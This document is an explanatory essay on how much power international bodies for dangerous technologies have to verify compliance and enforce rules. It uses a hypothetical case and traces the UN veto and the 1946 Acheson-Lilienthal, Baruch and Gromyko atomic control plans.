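# Mandate and Enforcement Power in International Bodies for Dangerous Technologies

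## Mandate and enforcement power: what the terms mean

Since 1945, governments have founded international bodies to control technologies that can do great harm. The first, in 1946, was a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Later bodies covered nuclear inspection, chemical weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and, in the 2020s, artificial intelligence. The founders usually gave these bodies broad aims, such as eliminating a weapon or restricting a material to peaceful uses, but much less power to make an unwilling state comply.

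A body's mandate is the set of aims and tasks that its founders wrote into its treaty or resolution. Its enforcement power is its ability to penalize a state that breaks the rules, or to stop the breach, without that state's consent. Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or records, whether a state is keeping its obligations. A body can verify well without having any enforcement power. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that IAEA staff inspect and weigh evidence but do not punish, and that the pressure on states comes from the UN Security Council and individual governments.

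Lawyers often use "enforcement" more broadly. In *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, a study of agreements on weapons of mass destruction, Dunworth (2019) counts any action that induces or forces a state to keep its obligations, from technical and legal help to public shaming, loss of privileges and sanctions. She treats compliance and enforcement as a continuum. For example, when a state admits foreign officials to its prisons under a treaty, it is complying with the treaty while the officials are enforcing it. This broad definition suits a study of how to help willing states. It is less useful for asking what happens when a government refuses, because technical and legal help stops working once the government no longer wants it. The narrower definition therefore includes a test of consent.

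Rabitz (2023), in *Technology and International Institutions*, draws a similar distinction between the scope and depth of international responses to new technologies. Scope is how much of a technology and its effects a response covers. Depth combines how precise the rules are, how binding they are, and what arrangements exist to support or check compliance. In these terms, a wide mandate with little power behind it is broad and shallow. But because depth combines several things, a body with precise, binding rules and no access to factories could be about as deep as one with good access and no say over what happens after an inspection.

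### Five powers

No authority above states can punish them for breaking treaties, as Dunworth notes, so governments decide how to enforce each agreement separately. They can grant or withhold at least five distinct powers.

| Power | With it, a body can | Without it, a body must |
|---|---|---|
| Setting binding rules | Adopt or tighten obligations that member states then have to follow | Recommend, or wait for each state to accept a change |
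| Obtaining information | Require declarations, records and answers by a deadline | Work from what states volunteer and from outside sources |
| Entering sites | Send inspectors to a place that the state has not offered | Ask for an invitation |
| Making a compliance finding | Decide formally whether a state has kept its obligations | Report facts and leave the conclusion to others |
| Imposing a cost | Suspend rights, cut off trade or use force without the state's consent | Pass the case on, or hope that states act |

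Strictly speaking, only the power to impose penalties is enforcement power. The other four powers still matter to enforcement, because governments will rarely agree to punish a state without solid evidence.

### An undeclared plant in Marovia

A hypothetical treaty has 100 member states, and each must declare every plant that makes a certain dangerous material. The agency that runs the treaty has a conference of all 100 members, a board of 30 elected states, and a director in charge of the inspectors. One member, the fictional state of Marovia, has declared three plants. Another member gives the director satellite photographs of what looks like a fourth plant in Marovia.

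The first argument is about whether the rule binds Marovia. The building in the photographs is unfinished, and the original treaty covered only working plants. Two years ago the conference voted, by the two-thirds majority the treaty requires, to extend the duty to declare plants to those under construction. Marovia voted no and never ratified the change. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the general code for agreements between states, an amendment does not bind an existing party that has not accepted it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. So Marovia may owe no declaration, even if the other 99 members do. Drafters can instead write a treaty so that a two-thirds vote binds every member. The conference then has real rule-making power, and a state that loses the vote must comply or leave. Suppose Marovia's treaty is of this stricter kind.

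The director now writes to the Marovian government, which has 60 days to answer under the treaty. This step does not require a vote. On day 59 the government sends 400 pages about its three declared plants, promises more, and demands to know who took the photographs. It has not refused anything. The director can declare the reply inadequate, but the government can always send another.

At the next board meeting, on day 90, the director asks to send inspectors. The outcome may depend largely on whether the board must vote to approve the visit or vote to stop it. If approval requires a simple majority of all members, 16 of the 30 must vote yes, and 15 states can stop the visit by voting no or abstaining. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) uses the opposite rule for challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of any site, requested by another state that suspects a breach. According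 to IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, an account from an Indian defence institute, the organisation's head passes the request to the suspected state at least 12 hours before the team is due at the point of entry. The convention's Executive Council can halt the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of all its members, within 12 hours of receiving the request, on grounds such as the request being frivolous or abusive. On a board of 30, stopping the visit would take 23 votes, so eight states could let it go ahead by not voting to stop it.

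Neither rule guarantees that inspectors will get into the site. On day 95 they land in the Marovian capital, and border police send them home, saying the site is a military base. Under a treaty with a right of entry, this refusal is itself a breach, which the director can report without knowing anything about the building. If the treaty required Marovia's consent to each visit, the same refusal would be lawful, and the director would still have only the photographs as evidence.

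The board next considers a compliance finding, at its quarterly meeting on day 180. In the invented treaty, a finding needs two-thirds of the board, or 20 votes, so 11 states can block it. Marovia has no vote on the question, but its diplomats can offer a guided tour of one building a week before the meeting, press friendly members to ask for another report, or lobby for softer wording. If a finding of "non-compliance" obliges the board to report the state to the Security Council, delegates who want to avoid that can instead express "serious concern" about the same facts, which requires no further action.

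Suppose the board reaches 20 votes. The conference can then suspend Marovia's voting rights and technical aid, again by a two-thirds vote. The agency has some enforcement power because it can impose this penalty without Marovia's consent, but a government that has spent heavily on a secret plant will probably put up with it. For anything more severe, the board relies on referral, which means passing its finding to another body, usually the Security Council, which decides what to do. Member states may also act on their own, for example by refusing to sell Marovia equipment. When a body makes the finding and states, markets or lenders impose the penalty, the arrangement is borrowed enforcement.

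### The General Assembly and the Security Council

Under the United Nations Charter, both the General Assembly and the Security Council may take up a case like Marovia's. Every UN member has one vote in the Assembly. The Assembly may discuss almost anything, but on questions of peace and security it makes recommendations to states (Articles 10, 11 and 14), which need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting (Article 18). If a question requires action, the Assembly must refer it to the Council (Article 11).

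The Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. In Article 25 all UN members agree "to accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. The strongest of these fall under Chapter VII of the Charter, where the Council can order sanctions or force. It works in stages:

- Under Article 39 the Council determines that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". It may then recommend a course or decide on measures.
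- Under Article 41 it may choose measures short of armed force, among them a partial or complete break in trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations.
- Under Article 42 it may act by air, sea or land if it considers that such measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". It need not try sanctions first.

Delegates therefore argue over whether a text says the Council "decides" on sanctions, which binds every UN member, or "recommends" them, which leaves each government free to choose. Marovia cannot object that a factory on its own soil is a domestic matter. Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but it makes an express exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The Council still depends on member states to supply troops and impose trade restrictions under Articles 43 and 48.

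Under Article 27, a decision of substance needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. Each permanent member's power to block a decision in this way is called the veto. The United Nations' *Voting System*, an official guide, adds that a permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it may abstain, and the text still passes if it has nine votes. Suppose that the Council votes on sanctions against Marovia, and 11 members vote in favour, three abstain and one permanent member, Marovia's ally, votes against. The draft fails. If the ally abstains instead, the draft passes with the same 11 votes. With only eight votes in favour, it would fail even without a veto, so any seven members can also block a decision by withholding their support.

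Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but no member can veto them. In the UN's early years, members disagreed about which questions were procedural. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* describes how, in 1949, the General Assembly recommended a list of matters for the Council to treat as procedural.

The same article requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, so that it does not judge its own case. The duty does not extend to Chapter VII, so if Marovia were a permanent member, it could lawfully veto the sanctions against it. Even under Chapter VI, compliance has become rare. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the research group Security Council Report, cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and very few since 1960.

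The group counts 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments from the UN's founding to the end of 2025. The Soviet Union and then Russia cast 155 of them, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 21 and France 18. The other two were cast in private meetings. These numbers are a rough guide to how often the veto has protected a state from enforcement. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), a table dated 7 April 2026, lists 60 vetoes under applications for UN membership, which have nothing to do with sanctions. Vote counts also leave out drafts that diplomats never tabled because they expected a veto. Abolishing or limiting the veto would require an amendment to the Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

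When a veto blocks the Council, the matter can go to the Assembly. Under a 1950 procedure called "Uniting for Peace", nine Council members can send it there by a procedural vote, which no permanent member can veto, or a majority of the Assembly's members can take it up. Since 2022, a standing rule has also required the Assembly to debate each veto within ten working days, unless it is already meeting in emergency session on the same situation. The Assembly can also set up its own bodies, as it did in 2016 to collect evidence of serious crimes in Syria when the Council was divided. But it cannot order anyone to act. Security Council Report finds only one occasion on which the Assembly used Uniting for Peace to make a recommendation on armed force, over Korea in 1951. In Marovia's case, the Assembly could call for an embargo by a large majority, but each government would decide for itself whether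 to keep trading.

### Consent and withdrawal

If Marovia had never joined the treaty, the director could not have demanded an answer to that first letter. A treaty in force binds its parties, but under Article 34 of the United Nations convention on treaties it creates no obligations for any other state without that state's consent, which must be express and in writing. A treaty rule may also bind outside states as custom, if states come to recognise it as law independently of the treaty. Otherwise, a state with a dangerous programme can avoid the agency's powers by staying out of the treaty, even if the agency has all five powers over its members.

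A withdrawal clause allows a state to leave a treaty lawfully. It sets out whom the government must notify, how long it must wait, and sometimes what reasons it must give. The state remains bound by its duties until the notice period ends. If a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to withdraw only with the consent of all the others, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. In those two cases, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

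The length of the notice period can determine whether a state is still a member when the board rules on its conduct. Suppose Marovia's treaty requires 90 days' notice, and the government gives notice on day 96, the day after its police turned the inspectors away. Marovia remains a member until day 186. The board votes on day 180, so its finding comes six days before Marovia leaves. If Marovia's allies get the vote postponed to the next quarterly meeting, the state will have left before the board reaches any conclusion, and the inspectors will have lost their right of entry.

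The remaining members have only weak remedies under the law of treaties. After a material breach, they may unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either between themselves and Marovia or among all parties. A member specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty only between itself and Marovia. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any other member may suspend the treaty for itself. These remedies make sense for a trade agreement, because the offender loses the benefits, but here they would release Marovia's neighbours from their own limits on the material.

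Marovia remains a UN member after leaving the treaty. It is still bound by Article 25, and its obligations under the Charter prevail over those in other treaties. The Council can still determine that the plant threatens the peace and order sanctions, because the test in Article 39 is danger to the peace, not the breach of a particular treaty. For the same reason, even a well-documented breach doesn't oblige the Council to act. Marovia's ally can still veto the sanctions after the withdrawal.

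## 1945–1946: a UN commission that could only recommend, and a plan for an authority that would own

The idea of putting atomic energy under international control predates the bomb. In July 1944, a year before the first test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr sent President Roosevelt a memorandum warning of an arms race. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Bohr wanted a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but gave no details of how control would work. That September, two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years, and suggested inspections by an international organization. Bush proposed specific steps in November 1945. A UN agency would first spread scientific information. UN inspectors would then start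 work while governments gradually exchanged data on raw materials and plants. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

On 15 November 1945 President Truman read reporters a joint declaration with the British and Canadian prime ministers (Truman Library, 1945). The three leaders proposed a UN commission with four tasks, but admitted that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee that "a nation bent on aggression" would not make atomic weapons. They offered to exchange basic science with any country that did the same, but withheld industrial know-how until someone devised "effective enforceable safeguards". That condition applied only to what the three countries would share. The commission was asked to propose "effective" safeguards, without the word "enforceable".

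### The Moscow meeting

The three governments still needed Soviet agreement, and the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers discussed the matter in Moscow that December. On the 23rd they argued about whom the commission would answer to. According to the US State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945), the Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, wanted it to work under the Security Council's direction, since the Charter made the Council responsible for peace and security.

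James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, had already accepted that the commission would report to the Council and not to the General Assembly, but he objected to "direction". The Council then had 11 members, and he thought that having 11 representatives take orders from 11 others from the same states would only slow the work. He also thought direction unnecessary for a body that could only make recommendations and reports. Ernest Bevin, the British minister, worried that the public would think the industrial side had been forgotten. As a compromise, he proposed that the Council could send special instructions in appropriate cases. None of the three suggested that the commission should do more than recommend.

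They put off the decision that day, and the text they published four days later gave Molotov much of what he wanted. On matters affecting security, the Council "shall issue directions" to the commission, and the commission answers to the Council. Any proposal for controlling atomic energy would therefore go first to the Council rather than the Assembly, and the Soviet Union had a veto only in the Council.

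### Resolution 1(I)

The Moscow communiqué included a complete draft resolution, which survives in the National Diet Library's *Incoming Message to CINCAFPAC [MacArthur] from Washington (War)* (1945), a cable to the American commander in the Pacific. The three powers agreed to invite France, China and Canada to co-sponsor it. On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly adopted the draft almost word for word as its first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised by … Atomic Energy*. The UN General Assembly's voting record (1946) lists 47 votes in favour and none against, with four of the 51 members not voting. Most of the governments that voted in favour had no part in writing the text.

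The new UN Atomic Energy Commission was to "enquire into all phases of the problem" with the utmost despatch, and to make specific proposals for:

- exchanging basic scientific information between all nations for peaceful ends;
- controlling atomic energy as far as necessary to ensure that states used it only for peaceful purposes;
- eliminating atomic weapons, and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction", from national armaments;
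- effective safeguards, through inspection and other means, to protect states that complied from those that cheated.

This mandate was very wide, covering a whole industry that barely existed, the abolition of a weapon that one member already owned, and other weapons that nobody had yet listed. But the Commission could only make proposals. It could not adopt rules, enter sites, make compliance findings, penalize anyone or require governments to answer questions, and the resolution forbade it to infringe on the responsibilities of any other UN organ. Byrnes remarked that nothing in the resolution compelled the United States to give the Commission information. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues noted his remark in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), the American plan that followed two months later, and replied that the Commission could not begin its work without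 some American secrets.

Each state on the Security Council had one representative on the Commission, as did Canada when it was not on the Council, making 12 governments in 1946. Canada was included because of its part in the wartime atomic work, which had made it one of the three countries behind the Washington declaration. The Commission could hire whatever staff it needed. The Council had to approve the Commission's rules of procedure, but only "as a procedural matter", a phrase Byrnes had asked for in Moscow, so no permanent member could veto them. The Commission's reports would be public unless the Council directed otherwise.

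The Commission had no inspectors, but it did not need them to draft proposals. Its founders expected it to design a stronger system that governments would then accept. Turning a proposal into a working system was the difficulty, because the Council had to take up the proposal and each government had to ratify the resulting treaty.

The last part of the terms of reference required work to proceed in stages, with the successful completion of each building the world's confidence before the next began. The State Department's own plan of December 1945, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, would have let the process move on before a stage was complete, but in Moscow Byrnes asked for the stricter sentence from the Washington declaration. The resolution did not say who would decide when a stage had succeeded, so a government that wanted to stop could always claim that the current stage had not succeeded.

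### Why the American consultants gave up on inspection alone

The United States began preparing its proposals before the Commission existed. On 7 January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, whose members included Bush, Conant and General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project. On 23 January, the day before the Assembly's vote, the committee appointed five consultants to study the problem full time. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and executives of New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric. They finished on 16 March, and the State Department published the result, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, as a basis for discussion and not as policy.

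The consultants first considered outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check compliance. They dropped the idea because the peaceful and military uses of atomic energy need much the same mines, materials and plants. If a government lawfully runs a reactor that makes plutonium as well as heat, inspectors have to show that some of the plutonium has gone to a forbidden purpose, and do so before it is made into a bomb.

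Barnard and colleagues thought this would take an enormous staff. They cite an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single uranium enrichment plant of the diffusion type, if a national government ran it. The inspectors would have to check individual people as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists and probably students worked. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that good scientists would take a job that consisted of looking for bad faith. They thought inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind the people they were watching, and would not know to look for new types of factory.

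The Acheson–Lilienthal report treated rivalry between nations as the central problem. A government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a reason to start its own secret programme, even if the neighbour is innocent. As long as each country ran its own dangerous plants, every plant would give the others grounds for suspicion, however many inspectors there were.

All of this was prediction, since no nuclear inspectorate had ever operated. The consultants still called inspection a vital component of any system, and they looked for a way to give inspectors less to do.

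### The Atomic Development Authority

They proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. A new UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and carry out all the mining. It would also own the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and sell the power from those reactors. Governments and companies could do the rest, much of it under licence. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved, or could solve with small alterations, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into material that could explode, and building the weapon.

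| Activity | Who would do it | How the Authority would control it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority | Owning or leasing the deposits |
| Enriching uranium, making plutonium | The Authority | Owning the plants |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | Monopoly |
| Power reactors using treated fuel | Governments or companies | Licence, design review, leased fuel, frequent visits |
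| Small research reactors | Governments, universities or companies | Licence, leased fuel, light inspection |
| Radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Governments, universities or companies | No limits on safety grounds |

Although the Authority was meant to prevent atomic war, it would also do research on explosives. The consultants thought it had to know more about bombs than any government did, or it would not recognize a new route to one. The resolution did not rule this out, since it referred to eliminating atomic weapons from *national* armaments.

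The plan's central mechanism was to let only the Authority mine uranium or run a plutonium reactor, so that any country doing either would be in breach, whatever reasons it gave. In the consultants' words, "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal". They compared the opening of an unauthorized mine to a red light. Nobody would need to wait for evidence of where the ore was going.

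In the fictional case of Marovia, the government could spend months sending documents about what its plants were for. Under the Authority, those documents would be irrelevant. Marovia's enemies would need to show only that the building was a forbidden kind of plant, even if unfinished, since any move towards building one was also illegal.

The plan was much weaker on how to find out what was inside a suspect building. The Authority's staff would be present in its own mines and plants. They could enter licensed reactors under the terms of the fuel lease, and its geologists would have the right to survey any region again when knowledge changed. For a suspected secret plant outside all of these, the consultants suggested that the Authority might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court. If the judges found the evidence adequate, the Court might "request" the government to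 let the Authority in. The consultants admitted that this idea raised many questions. A government that refused would presumably look guilty, but the request could not force it to admit the Authority. The consultants relied instead on their belief that no country could hide a programme running from mine to bomb, because it needed so many large and unusual plants.

Controlling the raw material was supposed to make a secret programme even harder. Any programme would need uranium, because thorium was useful only with uranium to start the reaction. The consultants expected prospectors to find many more deposits, but thought rich ones occurred only in special geological conditions, so the areas to watch would be limited. They claimed only that the scheme would hold for a decade or two, but even that was optimistic. Summerscales notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026), a history published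 by the Los Alamos laboratory, that by the 1950s prospectors had found that uranium was more abundant than people had believed, and controlling the mines was no longer workable.

### Denatured fuel

The line between dangerous and safe reactors depended heavily on the claim that uranium and plutonium could be "denatured", or mixed with another isotope of the same element so that they still worked as reactor fuel but did not readily explode. The Authority would lease out only denatured material. Because ordinary chemistry cannot separate isotopes of the same element, Barnard and colleagues estimated that a government that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs. They expected reactors using denatured fuel to supply about half of all atomic power and the Authority to produce the other half.

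Within two weeks of publication, the government had to qualify the claim about denaturing. In the US State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April, 12 scientists from the bomb project explained that a country could undo the denaturing with smaller versions of the plants at Oak Ridge, the American enrichment site. Building the plants and processing enough fuel for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A country that already had the plants would need only some months, so counting on even a year would be unwise unless inspectors could be reasonably sure that no such plants existed. With some materials, a bomb would still be possible after denaturing, though much less effective. Two of the 12, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas of Monsanto, had helped to write the original report.

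The scientists still expected denaturing to help, and pointed out that the report had never proposed relying on it alone. But Zaidi and Dafoe write that making such fuel unusable for weapons is not technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was. If they are right, the power reactors in the table belong in the dangerous group. The Authority would then have to run all of the world's atomic power stations or send inspectors into national ones, the arrangement the consultants had set out to avoid.

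### Seizure, American bombs and punishment

An agency that owned plants in many countries could lose them to the host governments. The consultants did not think the agency could defend its plants, and said that a UN guard would be little more than a token. They proposed writing a "strategic balance" into the charter and spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations. At the time, America's three main sites were all on its own soil, so other countries had only American goodwill to protect them.

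Suppose five countries each host one plutonium plant, and one government sends troops to seize the plant on its territory. Everyone would see the seizure, and the other four hosts could take over their own plants. The first government would gain no lasting lead, which might discourage it from trying. But this protection relies on the other countries also preparing for atomic war, from a roughly equal start. It also does little for a country with no plant, which would have to hope that one of the hosts was friendly.

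The balance would take years to build, and the United States would keep its advantage in the meantime. If the scheme collapsed halfway, the plants would still be in the United States. The Authority would first survey and control raw materials, so other countries would have to admit its geologists early, while limits on American bombs would come later. In the letter accompanying the report, Acheson's committee wrote that the United States need not stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority opened. It would have to stop at some stage, but the committee gave no date and left the decision to the American government.

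Barnard and colleagues were frank about this and had reasons for it. They thought the American monopoly would fade within five to 20 years anyway, and that sharing secrets with the Authority might shorten it. They treated the timetable as a matter for negotiation, which might decide whether other countries accepted the plan but did not affect whether it could work. But the timetable could also affect whether the plan worked, because the Authority needed access to the territory of every country with uranium, and a government that disliked the timetable could refuse access.

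The largest gap concerned punishment. The consultants wanted danger signals early enough for other nations, "alone or in concert", to take appropriate action. They did not say what the action should be, who would order it, or whether a permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Summerscales describes the intended enforcement as transparency and cooperative security rather than immediate punishment. The Authority would have had some leverage over its licensees because it could have refused to supply the fresh fuel their power reactors would periodically need. Against a government that opened its own mine or seized a plant, it could only have raised the alarm and depended on other states to act. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the Commission, later revised the plan to add penalties that no permanent member could veto.

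## 1946–1952: the dispute over punishment and the veto

On 18 March 1946, two days after the consultants finished their report, President Truman named Bernard Baruch as the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties, and Truman picked him largely because Congress trusted him. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US House of Representatives, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing. In return, Baruch assured the committee in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards.

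Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. He kept its central idea, the Atomic Development Authority, but objected that it left out punishment. When his team met Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups, everyone in those groups opposed adding penalties, apparently because they thought them unworkable in the politics of the time. Lilienthal conceded that his plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch thought the American people should know how little the warning amounted to. Among the military chiefs he consulted, Eisenhower and Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while Spaatz supported them. Truman approved Baruch's version.

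### Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946

Baruch presented the plan at the Commission's opening session. In the speech, published as Baruch's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. The treaty would fix penalties for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
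- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence, or against its terms.

Four of the five offences can occur before anyone has a bomb. The fictional government of Marovia, whose police sent inspectors home from the airport, would have committed the fourth even if no one knew what was in its building.

Baruch said the penalties should be as serious as the nations wished and as certain as possible, but he did not specify them. He suggested that the UN could also punish individuals under the principles of the Nuremberg trials. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret his penalties as including the possibility of atomic attack.

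Bernard Baruch told the delegates that any plan for punishment had to address the veto, since the Charter allowed penalties only if all five permanent members agreed. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, though he limited the demand to atomic energy.

Baruch's main reason was time. A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. In the Marovian case, the agency needed 180 days to reach a compliance finding. At that pace, half of the 12 months would pass before the Security Council started to discuss a penalty, and a veto could delay action for the rest.

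The consultants had worked with almost the same estimate but drawn the opposite conclusion. Wu quotes one of them on an imaginary country, Ruritania, whose ruler sends soldiers to take over a plant and needs about a year to make a bomb. Before he can finish, the other members, who have received no satisfactory answer about their missing inspectors, go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the plant. If governments would act this way, a year's warning is enough protection, and they don't need to agree beforehand on who gives the order. Baruch did not trust them to do so and wanted them to commit in advance.

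Under Baruch's plan, one of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its know-how only when the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Baruch gave no dates and left the sequence to the Authority's charter. In July, Truman wrote to him that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it.

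### Gromyko's plan of 19 June

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to begin with a ban on atomic weapons. He restated the terms two years later, in a debate recorded in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Governments would promise never to use, make or store the weapons. They would destroy all stocks, finished or unfinished, within three months of the convention taking effect. A breach would be a most serious crime against humanity, and each government would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violators.

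National penalties might deter a rogue company or scientist, but they would do little to deter a government with a secret bomb programme, because it would have to prosecute itself.

Gromyko left the rest to two committees, one to make recommendations on exchanging scientific information and the other to study how to ensure compliance, including through sanctions. He put off control and punishment until after the ban, without rejecting either in principle, and insisted that the veto stay. Only the United States had bombs to destroy in 1946, so the three-month deadline applied to it alone, and the deadline could expire before any inspectors were at work in other countries.

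He defended this order by arguing that governments had to agree on the purpose of control before they could control anything. When critics objected that some states might break a ban that had no controls, he replied that this was true of any treaty. He was right, but few other treaties expose the states that comply to so much danger, because a state that secretly broke this one would hold atomic bombs when its rivals had just given theirs up.

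| Power | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Setting binding rules | The treaty sets the rules; the Authority issues licences, and the line between safe and dangerous work can move | The convention bans the weapon; no body can add to the ban |
| Obtaining information | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium continuously | A committee recommends ways to exchange scientific information |
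| Entering sites | The Authority runs the dangerous plants, and its staff have access elsewhere | No right of entry; a committee studies methods of control |
| Making a compliance finding | Left open | Left open |
| Imposing a cost | The Security Council, with no veto | National courts; any action by the Council is subject to the veto |

Baruch's Authority would have had more power over states than any international body of the time, but it would have relied on the Security Council to punish them. In a memorandum of 12 July, his delegation proposed that the Council decide how to respond to serious violations. The Authority would rule on lesser matters, and the Council could enforce those rulings as procedural questions, which are not subject to the veto.

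Neither plan specified who would decide that a state had committed an offence. The gap was more serious in Baruch's plan, which called for swift punishment, because a government accused of "wilful" interference could argue for months about what it had meant to do. In its first report, the Commission asked for a swift and certain way to determine violations but did not settle who would make that decision.

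### Was the veto worth fighting over?

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, several prominent Americans thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the veto, including Dean Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce. By their reasoning, if the Soviet Union seized a plant on its territory, for example, it could veto any penalty or, if it had no veto, ignore the penalty the Council ordered. Either way, the other powers would have to choose between going to war and tolerating the breach. Wallace added that once a state had broken the treaty, the other signatories would be free to take any action they thought necessary, including war. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with the critics and call the veto "strategically irrelevant".

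They are probably right about a breach by a great power. But a permanent member can also use its veto to protect an ally. Colombia's delegate, Zuleta Angel, argued in February 1947 that if an accused state or its protector could cancel a punishment, the system would work only against the countries least likely to build atomic weapons (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Twelfth Meeting*, 1947). Enforcement against a great power's small ally would not have to mean a world war, because the Council could order an embargo instead. A protector that would never fight for its ally might still veto the embargo.

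The critics also wrote as if war were the only penalty that mattered. Governments are unlikely to go to war because another state has expelled some inspectors or opened a mine, but they might agree to cut off its trade. If the Council decides on sanctions, every UN member must apply them, including the offender's main suppliers. Under Wallace's arrangement, each signatory would do only what it was willing to, and countries outside the treaty could keep trading with the offender.

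The freedom to go to war that Wallace described was also legally doubtful. The Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except with the Council's authority or in self-defence against an armed attack, and a government that seizes an atomic plant on its own soil has not obviously attacked anyone. The American delegation seems to have noticed this problem, and in the July memorandum it suggested that the treaty could widen the meaning of "armed attack" to include some of the steps leading up to an atomic one. Parties to the treaty could then have used force in self-defence without a Council vote. This would have given Baruch much of what he wanted without changing the veto, but it would also have let any government decide for itself that a rival had taken the first step towards an atomic attack.

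So the veto did matter for breaches by smaller states and for the early stages of any breach, though that does not settle whether Baruch should have insisted on removing it. Wu recounts that the United States had itself insisted on a veto when governments drafted the Charter, because it would not let the Council send American troops into action without American consent. In 1948 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported that all the great powers still refused to let the Council use their troops without their consent. Baruch was therefore asking the Soviet government for a concession that American senators would not have made as a general rule. The concession was also unequal, because in 1946 the United States could usually count on a majority in the UN and had little need of a veto, while the Soviet Union was nearly always in the minority.

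It is also unclear whether the clause would have worked. Baruch's delegation argued that the principle of unanimity would survive because states would give up the veto voluntarily by signing the treaty. But a promise in a separate treaty does not amend Article 27 of the Charter. A permanent member that had already violated the treaty's rules on bombs could also break its promise not to use the veto, and the Council would then have to decide whether its vote counted. Zuleta Angel asked whether the Charter would need amending. He thought a supplementary convention might be enough and wanted the Commission to study the question.

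Wu cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official who worked on early arms control negotiations and who thought the demand let the Soviet Union reject the plan "for the wrong reason". Gromyko could defend the Charter instead of explaining how much inspection his government would accept. Bechhoefer also thought the Americans missed an opportunity in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed that a control body could decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Nobody pressed Gromyko to say which cases. Wu blames Baruch's stubbornness, but Baruch had resigned after the vote of December 1946, so his successors were at least partly responsible for the mistake, if it was one.

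### Three reports and a suspension

In July 1946 Gromyko told one of the Commission's committees that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The delegates then asked a scientific and technical committee whether control was possible at all. That autumn the committee reported that it had found no scientific reason to think effective control was technologically unfeasible, but it did not address the politics. The Soviet member called the conclusions hypothetical, because most of the information came from the Americans and he considered it incomplete.

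The Commission voted on its first report at the end of December. Ten governments approved it, none opposed it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Wu places this vote in the Commission, while Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council. The total of 12 fits Wu's account, because the Commission had 12 members, counting Canada, and the Council had 11. No member had a veto in the Commission, so the Soviet abstention did not block the report. But the report contained only recommendations, based largely on the American plan, and a treaty without the Soviet Union would have been pointless.

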